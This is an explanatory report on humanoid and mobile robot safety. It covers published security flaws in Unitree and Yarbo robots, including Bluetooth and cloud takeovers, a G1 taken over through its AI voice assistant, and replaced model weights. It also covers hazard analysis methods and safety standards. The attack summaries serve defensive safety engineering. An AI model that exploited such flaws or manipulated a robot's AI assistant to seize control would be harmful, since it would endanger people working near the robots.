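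Disabled or falsified sensing is harder to notice. Antipov reports that the Go2's software includes a command to turn off obstacle avoidance. According to The Robot Report, an intruder might also replace an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Staff could not detect this by reading the numbers, but they could compare the file with an approved copy.

Forcing an AMR to stop is mostly a nuisance, but a humanoid forced to stop may fall. In the Siemens study, the robot halts when valid radio messages stop arriving, so jamming the radio can stop it. Suppose, as before, that a humanoid falls in one stop out of 1,000. If an intruder forces a stop every minute and the robot resumes work by itself, it falls after about 17 hours on average, and a fleet of 50 has a fall about every 20 minutes. The Siemens robot waits for an operator to reset it, which would make falls much less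 frequent. But an intruder who can see the robot could time the stop for when it is in mid-stride beside somebody.

### The Unitree findings

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. The many findings about Unitree therefore do not prove that its rivals are more secure.

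An early warning was about a remote-access service on an older Unitree robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key and that its newer robots were unaffected.

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in four of the newer models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared built-in keys for Bluetooth setup and did not properly check the data they received, so somebody nearby could gain full control. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help.

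The published demonstration only restarts a robot, so it does not prove that an infection would spread through a real fleet. MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers could not reliably automate the exploit, which is hard to reconcile with the warning. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that any spread would depend on how owners configure and patch their robots.

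Alias Robotics published its own assessment of the G1 that month. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the robot sent data about its battery, joints and software to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying the owner. They suspected that it could also send sound and video but did not confirm this. Despite the flaws they found, they called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which reflects poorly on other manufacturers.

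In December 2025, researchers connected with the security company Darknavy presented more weaknesses at a hacker conference in Hamburg. heise's *39C3* reports that the G1's remote control used unencrypted radio with very weak authentication, so the team could steer other people's robots. They also gained full control of a G1 by speaking to its AI voice assistant. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu says that combining this attack with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service gave control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet. heise repeats the team's estimate that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s, but the company's 2025 shipments suggest that far fewer humanoids were exposed.

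The most important findings for physical safety came in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published two separate ways to gain full control of the computer that controls walking on the G1 EDU, a version sold for education and research. One starts from the robot's local network and the other from Bluetooth range, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The Bluetooth route also relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's key to any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot.

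Laflamme says in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks. Laflamme also showed a takeover spreading from one G1 to another, but tested only two robots in one room.

Unitree's response to security researchers has improved. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025 and say it stopped replying in July. It set up a security department later that year. In 2026 it fixed the cloud flaw about two months after Laflamme's report and paid a reward. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal.

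| Published | Weakness | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Bluetooth setup on four models | Unitree said on 29 September that most fixes were complete and would reach users soon |
| December 2025 | Radio remote control of the G1 | Unitree said only the next hardware generation could fix it |
| August 2026 | Two routes to the G1 EDU's walking computer | Cloud check added in July; firmware of 1 September reportedly blocks the Bluetooth route, but Laflamme has not tested it |
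| October 2026 | Command flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 | No known exploitation as of 24 October |

The October entry comes from OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026). Owners still have to install the firmware fixes, and nobody has published how many have done so.

### How far is this from an injury?

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) quotes a research review that found "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" on humanoids. The closest cases since then have been demonstrations.

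In December 2025, Shipei Qu of Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute while a reporter from the Chinese outlet Yicai watched. The robot stopped responding to its own controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, also mentions an out-of-control robot that injured a person's foot, but does not attribute that injury to an intruder.

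A test in May 2026 came closer to serious harm. Makris, in Germany, steered a Yarbo robot lawnmower towards Sean Hollister, a journalist lying in its path in the United States. Landymore's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* quotes Hollister's description of the 200-pound (90 kg) machine climbing onto his chest. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes the test as a near miss. Every Yarbo robot had the same built-in password, and access to one in effect gave access to the worldwide fleet, according to Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026).

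Few humanoids work near people, which partly explains the lack of confirmed injuries from intrusions. Criminals may also find it more profitable to steal data or halt a warehouse and demand a ransom. But an intrusion could be mistaken for a malfunction, especially when the manufacturer holds the logs and there is no independent investigation. The record is therefore good evidence that such injuries are uncommon, but only weak evidence that none has happened.

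### Faults without intent

Conventional safety analysis covers what could break, how often, and what would happen next. Unlike a contactor, which wears out whether or not anyone is near the robot, an intruder can wait for a person to come close and can try again after a failed attempt.

Redundancy also protects less well against an intruder than against random faults. Two contactors rarely fail together by chance, but someone who can reprogram the controller that operates both can disable them at once.

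If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, the chance that two or more have one in a given hour is about 0.5%. But if all the robots share a password, one intruder could affect every robot at once, so an emergency plan that assumes one faulty robot at a time would not be enough.

Security also lacks a stable failure rate. A published article can make a robot's software much easier to attack overnight, but it doesn't make a contactor less reliable. VicOne, whose tests The Robot Report describes, points out that an attack can create conditions that conventional test plans don't cover. The company sells robot security, but its argument follows from how the tests work, since testing only ordinary faults cannot cover deliberate misuse.

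### What an isolated safety controller protects

A safety controller is isolated if it receives signals directly from its own sensors and nobody can change its program over the network. An isolated controller can still brake an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) for a person, or enforce a speed limit, after an intruder has taken over the route planner.

A safety controller protects people less well near a humanoid, because an intruder who controls the walking computer could make the robot fall without tampering with the safety controller. This is why Laflamme's findings are serious. A barrier that keeps people beyond the robot's reach and falling distance would still protect them.

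An intruder may be able to reprogram the safety controller itself. In 2017, intruders planted malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A physical key switch on the controllers had been left in the position that allowed reprogramming. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows that running safety functions on a separate computer offers little protection if intruders can reach it over the same network and change its program.

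An intruder can also create a hazard by sending a controller false data, without changing its program. Suppose an AMR's safety controller selects its protective field using a load weight sent by the fleet server. If an intruder reports a heavily loaded vehicle as empty, the field may be too short for the vehicle to stop in time. A load sensor wired to the safety controller would prevent this attack.

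The stop command may also pass through an exposed computer. In the Siemens study, the command went through the G1's own computer, and someone in control of that computer could block it. Ordinary checksums detect accidental corruption but do not protect against forged messages, because an intruder can calculate a valid checksum just as the real sender does. Preventing forgery requires a secret key that the intruder does not have.

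An emergency stop button may have the same weakness. Gadget Review's *Why 11,000 Yarbo Robot Lawn Mowers Are A Security Nightmare* reports that Makris could override the mower's emergency stop remotely. If so, the button probably sent a request to software instead of cutting the power directly. If a machine can stop safely without power, wiring the button into the power circuit makes it much harder to override.

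### Joining the two assessments

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and calls the connections between zones conduits. A warehouse might put its office computers, fleet server, robots' main computers and safety controllers in separate zones. The conduit from the fleet server to the robots could carry only authenticated jobs. The safety controllers might send out status reports but accept no commands from other zones.

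The assessment team then considers what harm an intruder could cause in each zone and chooses a target security level, which describes the kind of attacker the protection should withstand.

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
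| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

The team compares the target security level with the level the equipment can provide and the level the finished installation achieves. A robot that still has the September 2025 Bluetooth flaw would probably fall short of level 2 unless something else blocked the connection, because anyone can download a working demonstration of the flaw.

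Unlike a performance level, a security level gives no probability, so engineers cannot multiply the two to get an overall risk.

The safety engineers can start by listing dangerous events, such as an AMR entering an occupied aisle with too short a protective field. For each event, the security engineers work out whether someone could cause it deliberately, through which conduit, and whether the same intrusion would also disable the protection. The safety engineers then check whether the proposed security measures create new hazards. For example, requiring a password for an emergency stop would keep out some intruders but could delay a worker trying to free a trapped colleague. New European laws will also require some protection against tampering.

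### Patching and re-approval

Security engineers want to install a fix as soon as possible, because attackers know where to look once a flaw is published, but safety engineers want to keep the software they tested, because any change could introduce a new fault. For example, a patch that closes a security hole could occasionally delay the balance program and make the robot fall.

Delaying security patches is also dangerous. Mayoral-Vilches says robot makers have often left known weaknesses open, for several years on average. If every patch needed six weeks of safety testing and a serious flaw appeared every month, a fleet would never be fully patched.

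Separating the safety controller from the main software eases the conflict between patching and safety assessment. Engineers should not need to reassess an AMR's emergency stop after patching its route planner if they can show that the patch leaves the safety controller and everything it relies on unchanged. They can install the patch on a few vehicles first and repeat an agreed set of braking and detection tests. Some fixes require no change to the robot. Unitree, for example, blocked the demonstrated Bluetooth route by adding an ownership check to its cloud service.

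A patch to the computer that controls a humanoid's walking is harder to approve. To show with 95% confidence that the patched robot falls in fewer than 1 out of 100 stops, engineers would need about 300 stops in a row without a fall. At five minutes per stop, the test would take 25 hours, and the result would apply only to the conditions they tested.

Until a patch is ready, the operator can reduce the exposure by moving the robots back behind barriers. Mayoral-Vilches also advises owners of Unitree robots to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. The security company Recorded Future (2026) recommends planning how to keep the business running if a whole fleet has to go offline. Such a plan matters most for flaws like the one in the G1's radio remote control, which Unitree says it cannot fix on existing robots.

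## How is a hazard analysis done before deployment?

Before a robot starts work, a team lists the ways it could injure someone, estimates how serious and how likely each injury is, and changes the robot or its surroundings until the remaining risk is acceptable. This works well for one job in one place, but less well for a robot that keeps taking on new jobs. Experienced analysts also often disagree about how likely an injury is.

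### The steps of ISO 12100

ISO 12100 is the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machines. The 2010 edition is still current, but a revision is well advanced. Voting on its third draft closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the limits of the machine: its purpose, its users, the space it needs, how long its parts last and the conditions it can work in.
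2. Identify the hazards in every phase of its life, including installation, cleaning and repair.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard by combining the severity of the harm with its probability.
4. Evaluate the risk, which means deciding whether it is low enough.
5. Reduce any risk that is too high, then go through the steps again, because a new guard can create a new hazard.

The probability in step 3 depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people could avoid the harm.

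The limits in step 1 also have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO's 2024 draft defines this as use that the designer did not intend, "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". One example is propping a gate open to save time. The standard covers only harm to people, although the draft notes that the same procedure works for animals and property.

Risk reduction follows a fixed order. Designers first try to remove the hazard through the design, for example by making an arm too weak to injure anyone. If that is not enough, they add safeguards such as fences and scanners. Warning signs, instructions and training come last. A weak arm is harmless even if other protections fail, whereas a scanner has to work and a sign helps only if people notice and obey it.

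### Who does what?

The maker analyses the robot, the integrator (the company that builds the robot into a workplace) analyses the whole installation, and the employer manages the risk that remains. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for makers and another for integration. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the standard treats a robot as partly completed machinery that becomes a working system only through integration. The maker may not know, for example, whether an arm will hold a sponge or a saw.

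ISO's draft distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user's measures. The employer therefore needs a list of the remaining risks and the precautions the designer expects it to take. The draft also says that a user who makes a change that affects safety can be the "designer". A warehouse that teaches its humanoid a new task may therefore take on part of the designer's job, probably while knowing less about the robot than its maker does.

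Learned software makes it harder to divide the hazard analysis between the robot's maker and the integrator. The maker knows which floors and loads the training covered, and the integrator knows the actual floor and loads. They have to share this information to find out whether the robot will be working outside its training conditions.

### An example: the jammed tote

In this hypothetical example, a 64 kg humanoid works in a fenced cell. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) bring totes weighing up to 16 kg through a low opening in the fence, and the humanoid lifts them onto a conveyor. About three times per eight-hour shift, a tote jams at the start of the conveyor, and a worker enters through a gate and spends two minutes freeing it.

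When the gate opens, the humanoid stops and balances upright. It keeps hold of any tote it is carrying so nothing drops. The cell's controller also signals the fleet server to hold the AMRs outside. After freeing the tote, the worker leaves, closes the gate and presses a reset button outside the fence.

The team begins by defining the limits of the robot's use. The robot may handle one type of tote, on a dry concrete floor, and only trained adults may enter the cell. The defined space must include the robot's reach and the distance it could fall. The team also records how long the gripper pads last. Foreseeable misuse includes crawling in through the opening for autonomous mobile robots because the gate is further away, overfilling a tote, and pressing reset for a colleague without checking that the cell is empty.

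The next step is to find the hazards. Experienced people can list many from memory, but a systematic method makes them less likely to miss one. Three common methods start from different questions.

### What if this part fails?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts. For each part, the team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect the failure would have, and what already prevents or reveals the failure. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) describes the method as bottom-up because it works from single parts towards the whole system.

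In the example, the gate switch could stick in the closed position, so the robot would keep working after the worker walked in. A second switch, and a program that compares the two, would reveal the fault. A gripper pad could wear smooth and let a tote slip onto the worker's foot, so the team might set a replacement date and monitor the grip.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) covers broken parts thoroughly, but it helps little with hazards that arise when every part works. It also needs parts with recognisable ways of failing. A camera can go dark or freeze, but there is no similar list of failures for the millions of parameters in a neural network.

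### What if this flow deviates?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with something that flows through the system. Engineers developed the method for chemical plants, where this is usually a liquid or gas in a pipe. The team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow and asks what each deviation would cause.

In a robot, the flow is often information. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP with five guide words for computer systems. The table applies them to the message sent to the fleet server to hold the AMRs. In the assumed setup, an AMR shortens its scanner's protective field to get close to the conveyor, so the scanner may not stop the AMR in time.

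| Guide word | What happens to the "hold" message | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | It never arrives | An AMR drives in and pins the worker's leg against the conveyor |
| Commission | It arrives although the gate is closed | AMRs queue in the aisle and block a walkway |
| Early | It arrives while an AMR is still docking | The AMR stops halfway through the opening, where the worker may trip over it |
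| Late | It arrives after an AMR has passed the opening | The AMR reaches the conveyor at the same time as the worker |
| Value | It names the wrong cell | AMRs stop at the neighbouring cell and keep coming to this one |

Stefanakos and colleagues point out that the results depend on how closely the finished system matches the design the team analysed and how imaginatively the team applies the guide words.

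### Which command would be unsafe, and when?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts use it to find commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if no part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it to real projects. The analyst defines the losses and hazards to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, identifies the unsafe commands, and then works out how each could occur.

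A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In a chemical reactor example from slides by IPA, a Japanese information technology agency, closing the water valve is a normal command but is dangerous while the catalyst valve is open. An analyst therefore has to record the situation along with the command.

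The diagram for the warehouse cell has several controllers. The cell controller commands the humanoid to stop and resume, using signals from the gate and the reset button. The humanoid's balance controller commands its legs to step, using joint and tilt sensors. The balance controller receives no signal about where the worker is. The next table shows the analysis of one command from each.

| Way of being unsafe | "Resume", from the cell controller | "Step", from the balance controller |
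|---|---|---|
| Not given | No injury: the robot stays stopped | The robot falls on the worker |
| Given in the wrong situation | The worker is still in the cell | The worker is standing where the foot will land |
| Too early or too late | The worker has not quite left | The step comes too late to prevent a fall |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply | The foot stops in mid-air and the robot falls |

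Two unsafe commands stand out:

- The cell controller commands the robot to resume while a worker is inside the cell.
- The balance controller commands a step while a worker is standing where the foot will land.

The first could happen if a colleague sees the open gate, closes it and presses reset. The cell controller treats the closed gate as proof that the cell is empty, although someone is still inside. The gate switch works correctly, as the door interlock may have done in the 2019 accident that ruptured a worker's intestines. A HAZOP could also find this hazard by applying the guide word "commission" to the resume message.

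The second is harder to spot. Suppose the tote has jammed between the conveyor's side rail and the robot's hands. The worker opens the gate, the robot stops correctly, and the worker pulls on the tote. If the robot's toes reach 15 cm ahead of its centre of mass and its hands are 1 m above the floor, a steady pull of about 94 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg tote, can tip it forwards unless it leans back. The balance controller, working as designed, then makes the robot step towards the worker to stay upright.

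In the constructed example, only STPA finds this hazard. The FMEA misses it because nothing is broken, and the HAZOP of the messages misses it because each message is correct and arrives on time. The methods overlap, since a determined HAZOP team could find the hazard by studying the commands to the legs, but STPA always requires the analyst to consider the situation.

It also shows that a better stepping program would not solve the problem, because the robot may hit the worker if it steps and may fall on them if it does not. The team therefore has to make sure that nobody is within reach while the robot is balancing.

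Real accidents can happen even when software works as designed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air, because the program had wrongly registered a landing.

Stefanakos and colleagues developed MammoBot, a prototype that uses two robot arms to support patients with little upper-body strength during breast X-rays, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. They analysed the procedure using SHARD and STPA, together with clinicians and patient representatives. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing, without any part breaking. This supports using such methods for robots that touch people, but it doesn't show how many hazards an FMEA would have missed, because they did not carry one out for comparison.

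### The hazard table

The team now collects its findings in hazard records. According to Gao and colleagues, each record should list who or what could be harmed, what triggers the hazard, which signals could reveal it and how severe it could be. In the constructed example, the worker is always the person at risk.

| Hazard | Trigger | Signal that could reveal it | Possible injury | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
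| Robot keeps working when the worker enters | Gate switch sticks | Two switches disagree | Fatal head injury | FMEA |
| Tote slips from the robot's hands | Gripper pad wears out | Grip force drops | Broken foot | FMEA |
| AMR pins a leg against the conveyor | "Hold" message arrives late | AMR moves while the gate is open | Broken leg | HAZOP |
| Robot restarts with the worker inside | Colleague closes the gate and presses reset | Scanner detects a person in the cell | Fatal head injury | HAZOP, STPA |
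| Robot steps onto the worker or falls on them | Worker pulls on a tote in its hands | Force on the hands while the gate is open | Crushed foot or chest | STPA only |

### From a hazard to a required performance level

If the team relies on a safety function to reduce a risk, it has to decide how reliable that function must be. This minimum is called the required performance level and is graded from a to e. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describes a decision tree for setting it, with three questions. Would the injury be irreversible, such as death or the loss of a limb? Is the person exposed often or for long periods, for example more than once every 15 minutes? Could the person avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly?

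The decision tree in the standard ISO 13849-1 turns the answers into a grade:

| Injury | Exposure | Person can avoid it | Person can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Rare and brief | a | b |
| Reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Irreversible | Rare and brief | c | d |
| Irreversible | Frequent or long | d | e |

The first hazard in the worked example is a robot that keeps working when someone enters. A blow to the head could kill, so the injury is classed as irreversible. The worker goes in three times a shift for two minutes, which counts as rare and brief. While freeing the tote, the worker is within reach of the arms and has their back to the robot, so they could hardly avoid a blow. The stop function at the gate therefore needs PL d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the conveyor jammed every ten minutes, the worker would enter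 often enough to raise the required level to PL e.

The grade applies only to the function that the team has specified. A gate circuit that meets PL d would still let the robot restart with a worker inside once the gate is closed. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the latest edition requires designers to specify what triggers each function, how the machine must react and how quickly, what happens if the power fails, and when the machine may restart. They also have to decide which function takes priority if two conflict, as "stop all movement" and "stay upright" do for a humanoid.

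If the worker's safety depends on the stopped robot not falling, the same answers lead to a requirement of PL d for its balance. Without an established failure rate for balance software, the team cannot show that the software meets PL d, so the team needs a precaution that protects the worker even if the robot loses its balance.

### Reducing the risk

The team starts with the design of the cell. It can widen the start of the conveyor so that totes jam less often, and lengthen the conveyor so that they jam outside the fence. Workers could then clear most jams without going near the robot. ISO's draft includes a similar measure, placing maintenance points outside the danger zone.

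The team adds safeguards for the jams that still happen inside. A lock keeps the gate shut until the humanoid has opened its hands, walked to a parking frame that holds it up, and switched off its motors, so that it cannot step or fall onto the worker. A scanner inside the cell prevents a restart while anyone is there, and a barrier closes the AMR opening before the gate unlocks.

Signs and training come last, since a worker in a hurry may forget a rule such as never pulling on anything in the robot's hands.

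The team then repeats the analysis, because the precautions have changed the hazards. The lock could trap somebody inside, so the gate needs an emergency release. The AMR barrier could come down on a hand. If parking takes 20 seconds, the delays total one minute per shift, but if it takes five minutes, somebody will look for a way around the gate. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions.

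### Adapting STPA to learned policies

STPA assumes an analyst can list a controller's commands and examine the logic behind them. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning may turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, with no separate steps to examine. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a version of STPA for such policies.

The analysts first define the losses, hazards and limits, as before. They then divide the task into phases instead of drawing a diagram of controllers. They train the policy on the whole task but test each phase separately, and describe the unsafe actions in each. To find out when these actions happen, they vary conditions such as sensor noise, motor delays and wind. They use the results to limit where the policy may operate and to change its training, then repeat the cycle.

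Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone delivering packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 m of its target. They trained it for 20 million steps and divided the flight into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance.

| Wind speed | Obstacle avoided |
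|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind and three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90%. The drone failed mainly because it swerved by the wrong amount. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training.

That conclusion is too generous. The tests that the study describes in detail used 20 flights each, so a 95% success rate means that one flight failed. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. On flights in calm air that counted as successes, the drone also came within 0.25 m of the tree, which the study defines as a hazard.

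The test shows that varying the conditions can reveal a weakness hidden by a 100% score. Senczyszyn and colleagues added wind to the training and penalised flying too close to obstacles, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed, so the test does not show that the full cycle makes a policy safer. They also acknowledge that people have to choose the phases, and that the method finds correlations more easily than causes and can miss rare failures.

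For the humanoid in the cell, the phases might be approaching the AMR, gripping, lifting, turning, placing the tote and standing still. Testing five tote weights, five levels of floor friction and five delays in each phase, with 20 runs per combination, would take 15,000 simulated runs. That is feasible, but the test would include a pull from a worker only if somebody had thought to add it.

### Do analysts agree with each other?

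In *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* (2018), Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues asked 25 people with machine safety experience to rate four hazards on several scales. On average, 83% chose the same severity level, but only 49% chose the same probability level.

In one hazard, similar to the jammed tote, a worker changes a tool on a lathe for ten minutes, twice a shift, with their back to a robot arm that could start unexpectedly and move at about 2 m/s. Depending on the scale, 74% to 100% of participants agreed on the severity, but only 33% to 54% chose the most popular answer for probability. Clearer wording did not help much, as average agreement was 46% even on the probability scale that the researchers considered free of flaws.

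People can also disagree about severity when an injury is moderate. In another case, a driverless vehicle could cause bruises or a simple fracture. On a scale with only two levels, 60% of the participants chose one level and 40% the other. The decision tree for performance levels (PL) also has only two levels of severity. If exposure is rare and there is little chance of avoiding the accident, one group would require PL b and the other PL d, whose limit on dangerous failures is a tenth of PL b's.

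IRSST's *Machine Safety*, a Canadian institute's summary of the same research, warns that a tool can amplify such disagreements if it gives one question too much influence. Severity has the most influence in the decision tree, since changing that answer alone moves the result by two grades.

The estimated risk also depends on the tool used. In *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) rated 20 hazards with 31 tools. Sixteen of the hazards received the lowest possible rating from at least one tool and the highest from another. For the robot hazard and the lathe hazard, 16 tools gave their highest rating and one gave its lowest. Some of this spread comes from the tools' scales, which had between 2 and 15 levels, but one tool put the loss of a fingertip in the same class as death.

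In the 2012 comparison, two teams of researchers separately rated the hazards from precise descriptions that included exposure times and possible injuries. They had only a few disagreements, mostly because one team had overlooked a detail. It therefore helps to write down such facts before scoring, and to have several people score separately and then discuss their differences. When a result is borderline, the team can choose the stricter grade.

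A standard for a particular kind of machine can also set the required performance level, which leaves less to judgement. DGUV explains that the decision tree is for cases where no such standard sets the level. The standard for balancing robots is still being prepared, so for now each team has to choose the level itself.

### Robots without a fixed list of tasks

The procedure starts from the limits of the machine, which are hard to define for humanoids because makers promote them as able to do almost any job. A robot that can switch from lifting totes to cleaning a kitchen has no complete list of tasks, and each new object or room brings new hazards. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* argues that the existing standards lack guidance for intelligent robots. ISO's draft revision adds a reference to the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence to its section on identifying hazards,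 but an analyst still has to work out what that behaviour might be.

One approach is to analyse each command for hazards as it arrives, as the SafeGate program does. But Obi and colleagues accept that no human-written library can cover every hazard in a home, and the language model that lists the hazards may miss some too.

A learned policy's lack of separate parts is easier to deal with, because the team can treat the whole network as one part and assume it might output any command the motors can carry out. The team then relies on a fence, a speed limit or a separate safety controller to make the worst command harmless. This works for an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) but less well for a humanoid near people, because the humanoid needs its learned balance controller to stay upright.

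STPA works from a diagram that the analyst draws, rather than from a list of parts. Gao and colleagues note that the method cannot guarantee that this diagram is complete. If it leaves out the coworker who presses reset, the analysis will probably miss that hazard.

The usual answer to all these weaknesses is to restrict the robot to certain tasks and places, and to repeat the analysis whenever something changes. In the example, a heavier tote, a different floor coating or a new version of the walking policy would each require a new analysis. A new version of the policy might make the worker's pull on the tote dangerous even if it was harmless before.

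Repeating the review for every task, site and update is sound but takes a lot of work, and companies already complain that risk assessments take too long. An operator with 12 tasks at five sites and monthly software updates would face 720 reviews a year. The team can reduce that number by showing that an update does not affect any safety function, as with security patches. The parking frame also helps, because it protects the worker whichever version of the walking policy the robot uses. A humanoid that shares an aisle with people has no such frame, so each new version of its balance controller could change the risk to everyone nearby.

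## What do standards and laws require?

As of early December 2026, no published international standard covers the main hazard of a walking humanoid in a workplace, which is that it can fall on someone when it stops working. Robot arms and wheeled vehicles have mature standards, but these don't cover balancing. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, should cover this hazard in workplaces from about 2028, though it would not have applied to any of the injuries at public shows. A new EU law on machinery takes effect in January 2027. American law relies mostly on employers' general duties, and China has just proposed mandatory standards for humanoids.

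### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

A safety standard is a technical document written by a committee, usually with many members from industry. Companies can normally choose whether to follow it, but it gains legal weight when a government, a court or a customer relies on it.

In China, national standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, and the law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that do not meet them. Standards with the prefix GB/T are only recommendations.

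EU law sets general safety requirements and leaves the details to "harmonised" standards. Once the European Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker may use another method but must then show that it meets those requirements. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, had this status in Europe. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition was published only as an international standard, without the annex that linked the old edition to EU law.

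In the United States, a standard serves mainly as evidence. A published standard that describes a hazard helps an inspector or a court decide whether an employer should have known about it. Customers and insurers can also write a standard into a contract, which makes it binding on the company that signs.

A standard for a specific type of machine takes precedence over general standards such as ISO 12100. There is no standard for balancing robots yet, so their makers have to work from the general ones.

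### Arms, wheeled vehicles and service robots

The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The design chapter in Part 1, which is for robot makers, is about three times as long as in the 2011 edition. The new edition also incorporates the contact limits for collaborative arms. It replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the arm's tool and task as well as the arm itself.

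The 2011 edition required performance level (PL) d for the safety functions of every robot. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes and accepts PL b for Class I, which covers arms that weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 N and move no faster than 0.25 m/s. The 50 N limit is below even the clamping limit for the face. Accepting PL b makes these small, weak robots cheaper to build. Every other arm belongs to Class II and still needs PL d.

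The 2011 edition did not cover cybersecurity. Makers now have to assess the threats to a robot and, if they find that an attack could create a risk, protect it with measures such as secure connections, user logins and encryption. The protection therefore depends on how well the maker assesses the threats.

The new edition also requires an arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, which a walking humanoid cannot do. ISO 10218 excludes the risks of moving around, so it does not cover walking. It may still cover a humanoid's arms in a factory, because an arm mounted on a mobile platform now counts as an industrial robot.

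ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including most autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), and requires PL d for the function that detects people. In the test, the vehicle has to detect an upright cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, roughly like a leg, and a cylinder 200 mm across lying on the floor. A scanner that sweeps a single plane more than 20 cm above the floor would miss the second cylinder. The standard does not apply where people may be unaware of the hazards, so it does not cover a delivery robot in a restaurant.

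The American standard R15.08 covers similar machines in industry. Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers and Part 2 (2023) is for integrators. The standard distinguishes between plain vehicles, vehicles with an attachment such as a conveyor, and vehicles that carry a robot arm, because an arm can reach over the area a scanner monitors while the vehicle is moving.

ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people outside industry. The 2014 edition is about personal care robots, and a broader edition for service robots was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide written for the French trade magazine Robot Magazine. A humanoid that dances in a shopping centre is hard to place under the 2014 edition because it is neither an industrial robot nor a personal care robot.

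| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial arms and their integration | Travel, homes, the public, medical use | Published 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks, including most AMRs | Balancing robots, people unaware of the hazards | Published, second edition 2023 |
| R15.08 | Mobile robots in American industry | Homes and public places | Parts 1 and 2 published |
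| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces | 2014 edition; revision near approval in September 2026 |
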